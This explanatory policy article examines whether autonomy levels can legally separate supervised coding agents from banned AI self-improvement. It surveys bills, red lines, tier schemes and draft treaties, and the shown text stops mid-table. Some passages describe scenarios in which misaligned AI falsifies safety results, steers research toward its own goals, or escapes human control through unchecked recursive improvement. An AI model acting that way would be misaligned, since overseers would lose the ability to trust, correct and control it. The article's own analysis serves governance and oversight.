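# Autonomy levels as a dividing line between permitted coding agents and banned AI self-improvement

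## Why coding agents and AI self-improvement need a dividing line

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps, using tools such as a terminal. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs and add features in ordinary products. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also use these agents on the software that produces the next model. Some proposals for regulating AI would allow coding agents under human supervision but ban AI systems from doing AI research on their own. They draw the line by autonomy, meaning how much a system does without human involvement.

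### What a coding agent does

A coding agent combines a language model, a program that produces text, with software that engineers call a harness. The harness carries out the commands in that text, such as opening a file or starting a program, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or a person steps in.

Suppose the button on a company's website that downloads a customer's invoices as a spreadsheet has stopped working. Fixing it is the sort of job a new employee gets. An engineer types, "The export button isn't working, please fix it." (The request comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post on how much of its own engineering the company has handed to its Claude models.) The agent finds the button's code and reads it, along with the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software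 still behaves as it should. The button calls a function that somebody renamed last week, so the agent plans to correct the name and add a test that presses the button. It edits the file and runs the tests. One fails because another page relied on the old name. The agent corrects that page too, reruns the tests and, once they pass, submits the change with a short description. After the one-sentence request, the only human work is a few minutes of review by an engineer, who then merges the change, adding it to the company's shared code.

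The same steps work on the code that trains an AI model. Training sets the numbers inside a model by running it on many examples and adjusting the numbers after each batch. The code that does this is ordinary software, with files, tests and bugs. Anthropic gives each model it releases an exercise of this kind, in which the model must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as it can without breaking anything the accompanying tests check. Claude reads the code, rewrites part of it, runs it, times it and tries again. This differs little from the work on the export button, except in what the software is for.

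In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the training code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The company cautions that the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains and does not carry over to real training runs. The exercise does allow a comparison of models with one another, and with people, on the same job.

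A bug fix much like the one for the invoices can also be work on the production of AI models. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

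OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 5, 2026), described the new coding model as the company's first "that was instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. OpenAI made the model available to everyone with a paid ChatGPT plan the same day.

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) argues that headlines about a model building itself went too far, because the tasks OpenAI listed (managing deployments, debugging, handling test results) are similar to those other software firms already give such tools. The correction is fair, but it makes a lawmaker's job harder. If work on a new AI model looks like the work at any software firm, an inspector cannot tell the two apart by watching the agent's steps.

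### From I. J. Good to recursive self-improvement

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than coding agents. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The argument depends on a premise not stated in the passage, that each improvement makes the next one easier to reach, or at least not much harder. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, progress levels off.

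The process is now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized. Broadly, RSI is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the next round of building. According to Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that pursues the goal with full autonomy. Anthropic uses the strict sense, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, and wrote in June that it had not reached that point. In the loose sense, the loop has been running for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create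 the next.

Automated AI research would drive such a loop. AI systems would do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from writing training code to choosing and running experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work by job. Research engineers mostly write code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineers' work, which is also what coding agents do for everybody else.

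People disagree most about the scientists' share. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

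Salvaggio, who disputes that RSI is near, argues that results like these come from tasks a computer can grade automatically, such as coding, and that skill at them does not imply the other abilities research needs. He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents tackled the research questions of unpublished conference papers and the papers' human authors graded the attempts. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, and at recognizing that an approach had failed and starting over. Anthropic's experiment does not refute this, since its agents were trying to raise a numerical score. But the company's reply to such doubts also has some force. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are already good at this.

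Toner and colleagues give two main reasons why people fear RSI. The first is that people could lose oversight of the research. Researchers could in principle check everything an AI system contributes, but they already struggle to understand the output of current systems, and an automated process would produce less that people can read and leave less time to read it. Competition between companies would also weaken oversight. The second reason, raised by some workshop participants, is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a system could turn the research toward its own goals. Anthropic describes a slower version of this danger, in which the rare faults of today's models compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

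The other reason is speed. If capabilities improve much faster, researchers, company executives, officials and the public all have less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. The gap may also widen between the models the public can use and those in internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. Outsiders would then be judging older systems than the ones developers use internally. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that AI works far faster than people do, so the process accelerates as AI does more of it. He called the pursuit of fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

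The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme outcomes are. Some saw AI tools in research as a mundane advance, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. They still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it.

### How much of their code AI now writes

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026, Claude's share had passed 80%. Anthropic counted the lines merged into production that it could attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the attribution is incomplete and the remainder includes files that no person wrote by hand either. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of all the company's code, including scripts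 and experiments.

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code, a figure from the registration document the company filed before its stock market debut. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) dates the figure to September 2026. The September and May figures may not count the same thing, so the ten-point rise may partly reflect a difference in definition. The 45-fold productivity gain in TecStudio's headline needs even more caution. In June, Anthropic had warned about an earlier eightfold rise in code per engineer that counting lines almost certainly overstates the real gain.

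All these numbers come from a company with something to sell. The June post appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and critics interviewed for *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubted that its accompanying call for a possible slowdown was sincere. But a company that misleads investors in a share filing risks being sued, and OpenAI's account of how its own staff work is broadly consistent with these numbers.

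The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to autonomy. An engineer can report that AI wrote 90% of the code whether they approve every line or none. Anthropic published a more relevant measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from essentially nothing in February. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people still supervise. About 90% of the work involved at least "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction. Some 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,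 has separately tried to estimate how much all this speeds up the research.

### Where a ban would fall

A legislator who wants to stop AI systems from improving AI has to say what is forbidden, and the obvious wordings don't work. Toner and colleagues define the automation of AI research as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D". That broad definition is fine in a workshop report, but in a statute it would cover a student who asks a coding agent to repair the script that feeds data to a small model, and perhaps the company that sold the agent. Millions of programmers use coding agents, and few could say with confidence whether a given repair speeds up AI research somewhere.

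An exemption for coding agents would solve that problem but create a worse one, because frontier developers do much of their automated research with coding agents. Training code, experiment scripts and the fix for the crashing training jobs would all qualify as coding, so a developer could carry on as before. Drawing the line by model would not help either, because GPT-5.3-Codex was used to work on its own training before it was released to paying subscribers.

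Autonomy is attractive as a boundary because it allows regulation of how people run a tool without restricting the tool itself. Capability is what a system can do, whatever its operator allows. An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much the system does without human involvement in a given deployment, so one model can operate at several levels depending on its settings. An autonomy cap forbids operation above a stated level, either for all work or only for AI research. The programmer with the broken export button, who reads the change before merging it, would stay well below any likely cap. A company that let agents choose experiments, run them and train the next model without human approval would exceed it. The cap is also relevant to both fears, because a person who must approve each important step can see what is happening, and the process has to wait for their approval.

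The cases in between are harder, such as that of the engineer with the crashing training jobs, who set the task and received a confirmed fix two hours later. A rule could require a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot take specified steps until a person approves them. Whether those two hours of work were legal would then depend on which steps the rule named and whether the repair counted as AI research. A rule that accepted a human on the loop, who watches and can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself, might permit the work if the engineer was watching. Anyone setting a time limit would have to justify allowing two hours but not ten.

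Approval can also become a formality. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Every developer in that position has a commercial reason to require fewer approvals. If people approve whatever they receive, the loop may run nearly as fast as it would without them. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a change from one approval per step to one per day, since the model, the code and the computers could all stay the same.

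## Rules that would make human involvement the limit

In March 2024, almost a year before Anthropic previewed Claude Code, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and listed things that no AI system should be able to do. One was to improve itself without human approval. Lawmakers and writers have since proposed several similar rules. They differ in how much people would have to do for AI self-improvement to be legal, and some base the limit on something other than human involvement.

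### The 2024 red line

The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together experts from China and the West. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, known for their research on neural networks, signed the list. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, also signed it.

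IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", which closes a loophole, since a model that trains a successor has not strictly changed itself. Any work on AI that people approve and help with is still permitted, so human involvement determines what is allowed.

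Approval and assistance are separate requirements, because a person can approve work with a signature but has to contribute to it to assist. The engineer who had Claude trace the crashing training jobs did both at the start, by setting the task and giving Claude what it needed. If approval of a task covers every step toward it, a manager could approve "improve the next model" once and let agents work on it for months, making only a nominal contribution to meet the assistance requirement. If every step needs its own approval, the engineer would have had to agree to each setting that Claude tried.

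An agent that holds the password to a training cluster could start a run without asking anyone, even if it never does. A developer who took the words "be able to" literally would therefore have to withhold the password or program the cluster to reject unapproved jobs. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by people from red lines on harmful behavior by AI systems, such as unauthorized self-replication. The Beijing scientists' rule covers the behavior of systems. An autonomy cap applies to the people who run them, which suits a statute better because a court can hold a company responsible for removing an approval step.

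The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later specified that developers would have to convince the authorities of their own country. Senior Chinese officials who saw the proposal on the second day of the Beijing meeting responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

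A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, observed that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they did not try to write those criteria but proposed safeguards that developers should have in place by the time they reach certain thresholds. A company reaches the earlier threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, and should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. The threshold measures how far a company depends on AI, so a company could reach it even if its engineers approve every change. They also describe their thresholds as communication tools,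 not triggers for action.

As red lines gained supporters, their wording became less specific. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. According to the encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter prescribes no specific lines but suggests candidates, including a ban on AI systems that replicate autonomously. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Athens named loss of control as one of seven areas for red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) cautions that the specific lines gathered notable support but not full consensus.

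### Bills against self-improving AI

In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act in the US Congress. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, had not seen the bill and relied on a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, which is why Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the measure as temporary.

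Despite the bill's title, human involvement only partly determines what the bill bans. It matters for the ban on models that alter their own controls, because a model whose engineers change its shutdown procedure has not changed it on its own. Whether it matters for the other ban depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. Under the loose definition some companies use, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been illegal, since OpenAI used it on its own training. If the term has Anthropic's strict sense of a loop without people, the ban might not cover any model in use today. A court would need a definition, and the summary, as Stan reports it, does not include one.

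The Beijing red line would presumably let an engineer approve an improvement, but under Khanna's bill, the approval that lifts the ban would have to come from a federal agency. A forbidden project would stay illegal even if an engineer read every line of it. The agency would also write safety rules and license the training and deployment of models. Khanna based the plan on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

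California legislators have moved in the same direction. According to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), a state senator introduced a package on December 7, 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and stronger human oversight of AI systems. Three days earlier, Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* had announced safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities". The word "pacing" suggests the concern is how fast AI improves. An autonomy cap would address speed only indirectly, through the time people take to approve things.

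Another bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the federal government track AI self-improvement, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Its Republican co-lead, Pat Harrigan, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to be able to observe these capabilities as they develop. The bill would forbid nothing, so every level of autonomy would remain legal, but it could produce the measurements that a later cap would need.

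### Five tiers in place of one line

The most detailed scheme comes from a column in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, republished by the news site Huxiu as *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"). The column divides AI's role in AI research into five tiers, with stricter conditions at each higher tier.

| Tier | What the AI system does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | No extra restrictions |
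| 2 | Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolated operation, with logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and modifies structures by itself | Limits on resources and permissions, mandatory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Special license, continuous audit |
| 5 | Improves itself in a complete recursive loop | No unsupervised development in principle; strictest safeguards and joint international assessment for every experiment |

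The limit depends on how much of the research loop the AI system performs. The column divides a complete loop into five steps. The system finds its own weaknesses, proposes new algorithms or training methods, and makes the changes to produce a new version. It independently judges whether the new version is better and whether it has new safety problems. The new version then starts another round, with less reliance on people each time.

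The column concludes that, by this standard, no publicly known system had completed the loop as of July 2026. People at OpenAI set the training goals, basic architecture and computing budget for GPT-5.3-Codex and made the final decisions. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025, uses a Gemini model to generate candidate algorithms, scores them automatically and keeps the better ones, but people write the scoring function. HyperAgents, from researchers at Meta, can rewrite even the part of the program that does the rewriting, but it does not retrain the underlying model, and people supply its computing power and test environment.

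Repairing the export button clearly belongs in tier 1 and AlphaEvolve in tier 2. The agents that designed their own experiments on Anthropic's AI safety problem probably belong in tier 3, so Anthropic would have needed outside testing but no special license.

The boundary of tier 4 is much less clear, because "most of the research process" depends on what one counts. Claude was already doing most of the work at Anthropic if one counts lines of merged code. But people still chose the research questions and decided which findings went into the next model, so anyone who counts decisions would put the company in a lower tier. A developer that wanted to avoid the license would have an incentive to count decisions.

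The ban on unsupervised development in tier 5 also conflicts with the column's own definition, under which a complete loop needs people less each round. A developer could start a tier 5 experiment under full supervision and break the rule just because the experiment worked.

The column adds four "gates" to the tiers, which are controls on how a system operates. One limits the system's permission to modify itself or do original research, and another controls its access to key resources. A third requires separate parties to handle separate steps, so that no single system can close the loop and the system that proposes a change does not also grade it. The last requires human approval before any major change takes effect. If that approval became a rubber stamp, it would do less damage than under the Beijing red line, because the other gates would still apply.

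### Full autonomy as the danger but not the legal test

Some writers regard autonomy as central to the danger but would not have inspectors check it. Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. That excludes a highly autonomous agent that can only repair websites, because it lacks generality, and a brilliant general model that only answers questions, because it lacks autonomy. On this view, a coding agent becomes dangerous as it gains the qualities it lacks, and capping autonomy would be one of three ways to prevent the combination.

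In the essay's chapter *How to not build AGI*, however, Aguirre (2025) argues that the law should separate what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. The prohibition would apply mainly to a runaway process that leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It should be defined as crisply as possible and be practical to enforce. Powerful general systems that already exist have many gray areas, which Aguirre would leave to strong institutions.

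The main tool is controlling computing hardware, since officials can count chips and audit their use. Chips could carry built-in limits on where they work, which other chips they connect to and how much computation they perform before the user needs new permission. Aguirre warns that developers can usually get around a local ban by moving, so the prohibition has to be international.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws the distinction by autonomy more sharply than any other work. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, which it distinguishes from the AI-assisted research of the time.

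In their example, one AI system does world-class research at 100 times human speed. A developer running 10,000 copies would have, on paper, the labor of a million researchers. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The three expect that people who started such a process at full speed would most likely lose control of it.

Yet they do not propose to outlaw it. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would restrict and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They rely on deterrence instead. Each state would know that its rivals would sabotage any bid it made for AI dominance, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centers if necessary. This threat would give states leverage to demand inspections, and inspections would show which facilities only run consumer services.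 Everyday AI products, presumably including coding agents, would then be safe from attack.

The paper's two categories, assistance and full autonomy, leave a wide gap between them. The research tasks that Claude was "leading" at Anthropic in August 2026, under human supervision, fall into that gap. A state could not use the definition to decide whether to sabotage a rival at that stage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a review of the paper, doubts that states would recognize the decisive moment, because superintelligence is much harder to define than a nuclear bomb. He also insists on the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". In his view, people who hold control in name but cannot use it have already lost it.

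### Calls that leave the limit open

Several appeals in 2026 called for limits on self-improvement without saying where to set them. Anthropic's June post proposed a coordinated, verifiable mechanism to slow or pause AI development. The Economic Observer column objects that the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI are based on a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe, and do not divide the research loop into parts that a regulator could control separately.

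In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request implies that the tools did not yet exist.

In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit the use of RSI at once, until research has made it safe. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, repeated the demand on its behalf in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026). Brakel's statement does not define RSI or name the research that would end the restriction. Under the strict definition the demand is hard to apply, since companies cannot limit a practice that none has yet achieved. It makes sense only if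 RSI includes the partial automation that companies already practice, which raises the question of how much automation is too much. Also in September, the forum AI Safety Connect called for limits in its "Statement on RSI 2026".

In a letter published on Senator Andrew Gounardes' website under the title *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, state legislators asked the frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Appeals like these can gather support without defining their terms, but companies that endorse them can still disagree about whether a particular piece of work is over the limit.

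### A limit set by capability

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, based their limit on a system's capabilities instead. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind. It would also pause development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

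Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to models with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to modify their own functions. This is the closest the bill comes to addressing self-improvement. Because the wording refers to a capacity, a model could be illegal even if its operator never let it modify itself.

Under this bill, supervision would not affect whether a model counts as superintelligent. A programmer who reads every change before merging it could lose a coding agent because the model inside it performs too well in other fields. A less capable model that ran AI experiments for weeks without supervision would be allowed unless it had one of the precursor characteristics. An autonomy cap would allow the supervised coding agent and ban the unsupervised model.

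A clear advantage of capability as a legal test is that a regulator can examine a model directly, without learning how thousands of employees use it. But developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it, so the bill requires them to submit plans in advance. The phrase "a broad range" is also vague enough that lawyers could argue over whether it covers models already on sale. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A cap on autonomy could be one such approach because it would let companies keep selling their existing models.

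### The argument for an autonomy line

Behind the rules that make human involvement the limit lies an argument that their supporters seldom spell out:

1. The danger of automated AI research lies in loops that run without people.
2. Supervised agents deliver most of the economic value.
3. The law can tell supervised agents from loops without people.
4. Regulators can check which of the two a company is running.

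If all this is true, a ban on the unsupervised loop removes most of the danger and leaves most of the value.

The best support for the claim about danger comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue that a fast enough loop would outpace human understanding and that people could not return to a safer state after losing control. But the same paper describes a slower loss of control in which people stay involved throughout. Managers hand one decision after another to AI systems because competitors do, and each step looks sensible, but in the end nobody can run the organization without those systems. Clymer and colleagues add dangers that could arise even with human supervisors present. A misaligned agent could falsify safety results that people then approve, and governments could fall behind because capabilities improve quickly.

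So the people involved have to be able to understand the work and stop it, not just be present (see "When human approval is meaningful"). The premise also assumes that approval would slow the research, which is covered in "Whether human approval would slow self-improvement". Sanders and Casar would also object that a superintelligent system would still be illegal under their bill even if people had approved every step. An autonomy limit is therefore more convincing as a way to gain time and keep the research visible than as a guarantee about what the research produces.

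The case of the crashing training jobs suggests that the cap could preserve most of the agents' economic value. If an engineer had spent two extra hours approving Claude's steps, the company would still have saved most of the two or three days that such a repair normally takes. The saving shrinks when one engineer has to supervise fifty agents, because each approval then delays other work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to hurt companies that insist on oversight, and "Commercial pressure toward more autonomy" covers how strong that pressure is. If most of the value comes from removing the supervisor, the cap would lose nearly as much value as a ban on the agents.

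A cap on all work only has to separate supervised from unsupervised work. A cap on AI research alone also has to separate AI research from other software work, which is harder, as the examples of the export button and the training code showed. "How autonomy levels are defined" and "Run length as a measure of autonomy" cover the first distinction, and "Which work counts as AI self-improvement" covers the second, along with a draft treaty from MIRI. The Economic Observer's tiers suggest that a single dividing line may not suit the problem, but each extra tier adds another boundary for companies and regulators to dispute.

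In practice, the proposals differ most in how they would check compliance. Aguirre wants definitions precise enough for inspectors to verify and focuses on chips because officials can count them. Human approval is harder to inspect because the only evidence of it is often a record the company itself keeps. To address this, the Economic Observer column proposes experiment logs that nobody can alter, Khanna proposes independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would report only whether a facility complies, without revealing its secrets.

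These rules would have little existing oversight to build on. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the US and British government institutes tested models only before outside release and had no way to follow what developers did with them internally. "Whether regulators could observe an autonomy limit" and "Whether regulators could enforce an autonomy limit" discuss what it would take to change that. Without monitoring and enforcement, a cap would mainly restrain the companies that chose to obey it, and they would fall behind those that did not.

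## Which work counts as AI self-improvement

An autonomy cap that applies only to AI research needs a definition of AI research. The broadest definition is based on the work's effect. Toner and colleagues count any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including collecting data, developing training procedures, designing and making better chips, and building tools for models to use. But a programmer may not learn how a piece of work affects AI until long after finishing it, if ever.

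### Code, data and cooperation

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sorts self-improvement by what gets better and compares each type to a part of human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the code and designs of AI systems, such as model architectures, training algorithms and chips. "Memetic" improvement works through data that AI systems produce and later systems reuse. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved this way. Its design stayed fixed while it learned from games against itself, until it played chess, shogi and Go better than any person. "Cooperative" improvement comes from dividing labor among many agents. Specialists need fewer resources for the same work, and the group uses what it saves to run more agents and specialize further. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much cooperation will matter, because agents in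 today's groups are mostly copies of the same general model and gain mainly by working in parallel.

These categories help show where a loop could arise, but they are too broad for a statute. The data category covers anything an AI system produces that later saves effort for itself or another system, including software tools, proofs and an agent's own notes. If the agent that repaired the export button also recorded the function's new name in its notes file so it could find the function faster next time, that would be self-improvement through data on a tiny scale. A law that used this category would need a minimum size, and the report does not propose one.

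Engineers also separate improvements to a model from improvements to the software around it, called the harness. Clearer instructions, more tools or a better way of splitting up a job can let the same model complete tasks it previously failed. HyperAgents, the Meta system that rewrites its own program, mostly changes the harness. A ban on AI systems that modify models would not cover HyperAgents, but a ban that included the harness would also cover any business that lets an agent tune its own instructions.

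Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement means. Genewein and colleagues use it to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, and they would accept the name "recursive auto-improvement". The word still matters in a statute, because a company that used a rival's agent to train its own model could argue that no system had improved itself. A careful law would refer to AI systems improving AI systems, much as the Beijing red line also covers the creation of new AI systems.

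### Routine development and a closed loop

Some definitions depend on how much of the loop runs without people, regardless of the type of work. The column republished by Huxiu counts only a complete five-step loop, from finding a weakness to starting the next round. This definition is easy to apply for now because no publicly known system had run the whole loop without people by July 2026. But a company can easily avoid it by leaving one step to a person.

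The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as strictly as Anthropic does, as a process that needs no human intervention. Because autonomy is part of this definition, a ban on self-improvement in this sense would already be an autonomy cap, set at the very top of the scale. The ban would not cover a project in which agents did everything except choose between two finished models.

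The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on security policy, has looked for a lower boundary. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by two conditions. An AI system must improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", and it must then use the improved version to make further improvements.

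By that standard, Claude's repair of the crashing training jobs was routine, because it restored the training process without making any model more capable. Harder cases depend on how "meaningfully" is interpreted and on what a developer does with the improved version, which an inspector cannot know while the work is under way. The Institute for Security and Technology expects gains to accumulate across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than a single breakthrough that would mark the boundary. The institute began the project in August with an $875,000 grant, and acknowledged in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that nobody had agreed on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

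### Article VIII: a list of subjects

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define restricted work by subject. They wrote this draft treaty at MIRI, and Article VIII of it covers research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four subjects:

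- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed
- training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the treaty's limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. A Research Controls division sorts restricted work into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which must stop.

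Whether work counts as restricted research does not depend on who does it. Designing a more efficient AI chip is restricted research even when an engineer does it by hand, and an agent that searches for new drugs for months without supervision is not doing restricted research. The research is restricted because better algorithms undermine a limit on computing power, whether a person or an agent finds them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models.

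The qualifying words in Article VIII are its weak point. According to Genewein and colleagues, gains in algorithmic efficiency come mostly from many small changes. A hundred successive improvements of 1.1% multiply to a threefold gain (1.011¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3), though none is dramatic on its own. If the division judged each change separately, most of a year's progress could pass as unrestricted.

*Article VIII*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. It restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", however small the gain. This closes the gap for small changes, but it also restricts much routine maintenance at any company that trains such models.

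Both versions leave unclear cases to the Research Controls division, which answers researchers' questions and can help redraw the categories. Scher and colleagues compare it to the American agency that decides which information about nuclear weapons is secret. An agency can work with vague definitions if questions arrive slowly enough. If a single company had tens of thousands of agents at work, the division would have to rule on kinds of work in advance and leave companies to classify individual tasks.

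### Five hard cases

The definitions disagree on ordinary examples. In the table, "in" means that the definition covers the work.

| Work | Effect on AI (Toner and colleagues) | MIRI's Article VIII (Scher and colleagues) | Complete five-step loop (Huxiu) | Can a regulator tell from the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent speeds up a numerical library | In, if it speeds up AI development | Out, unless the saving is dramatic | Out | No |
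| Agent writes training data | In | Unclear | Out | Rarely |
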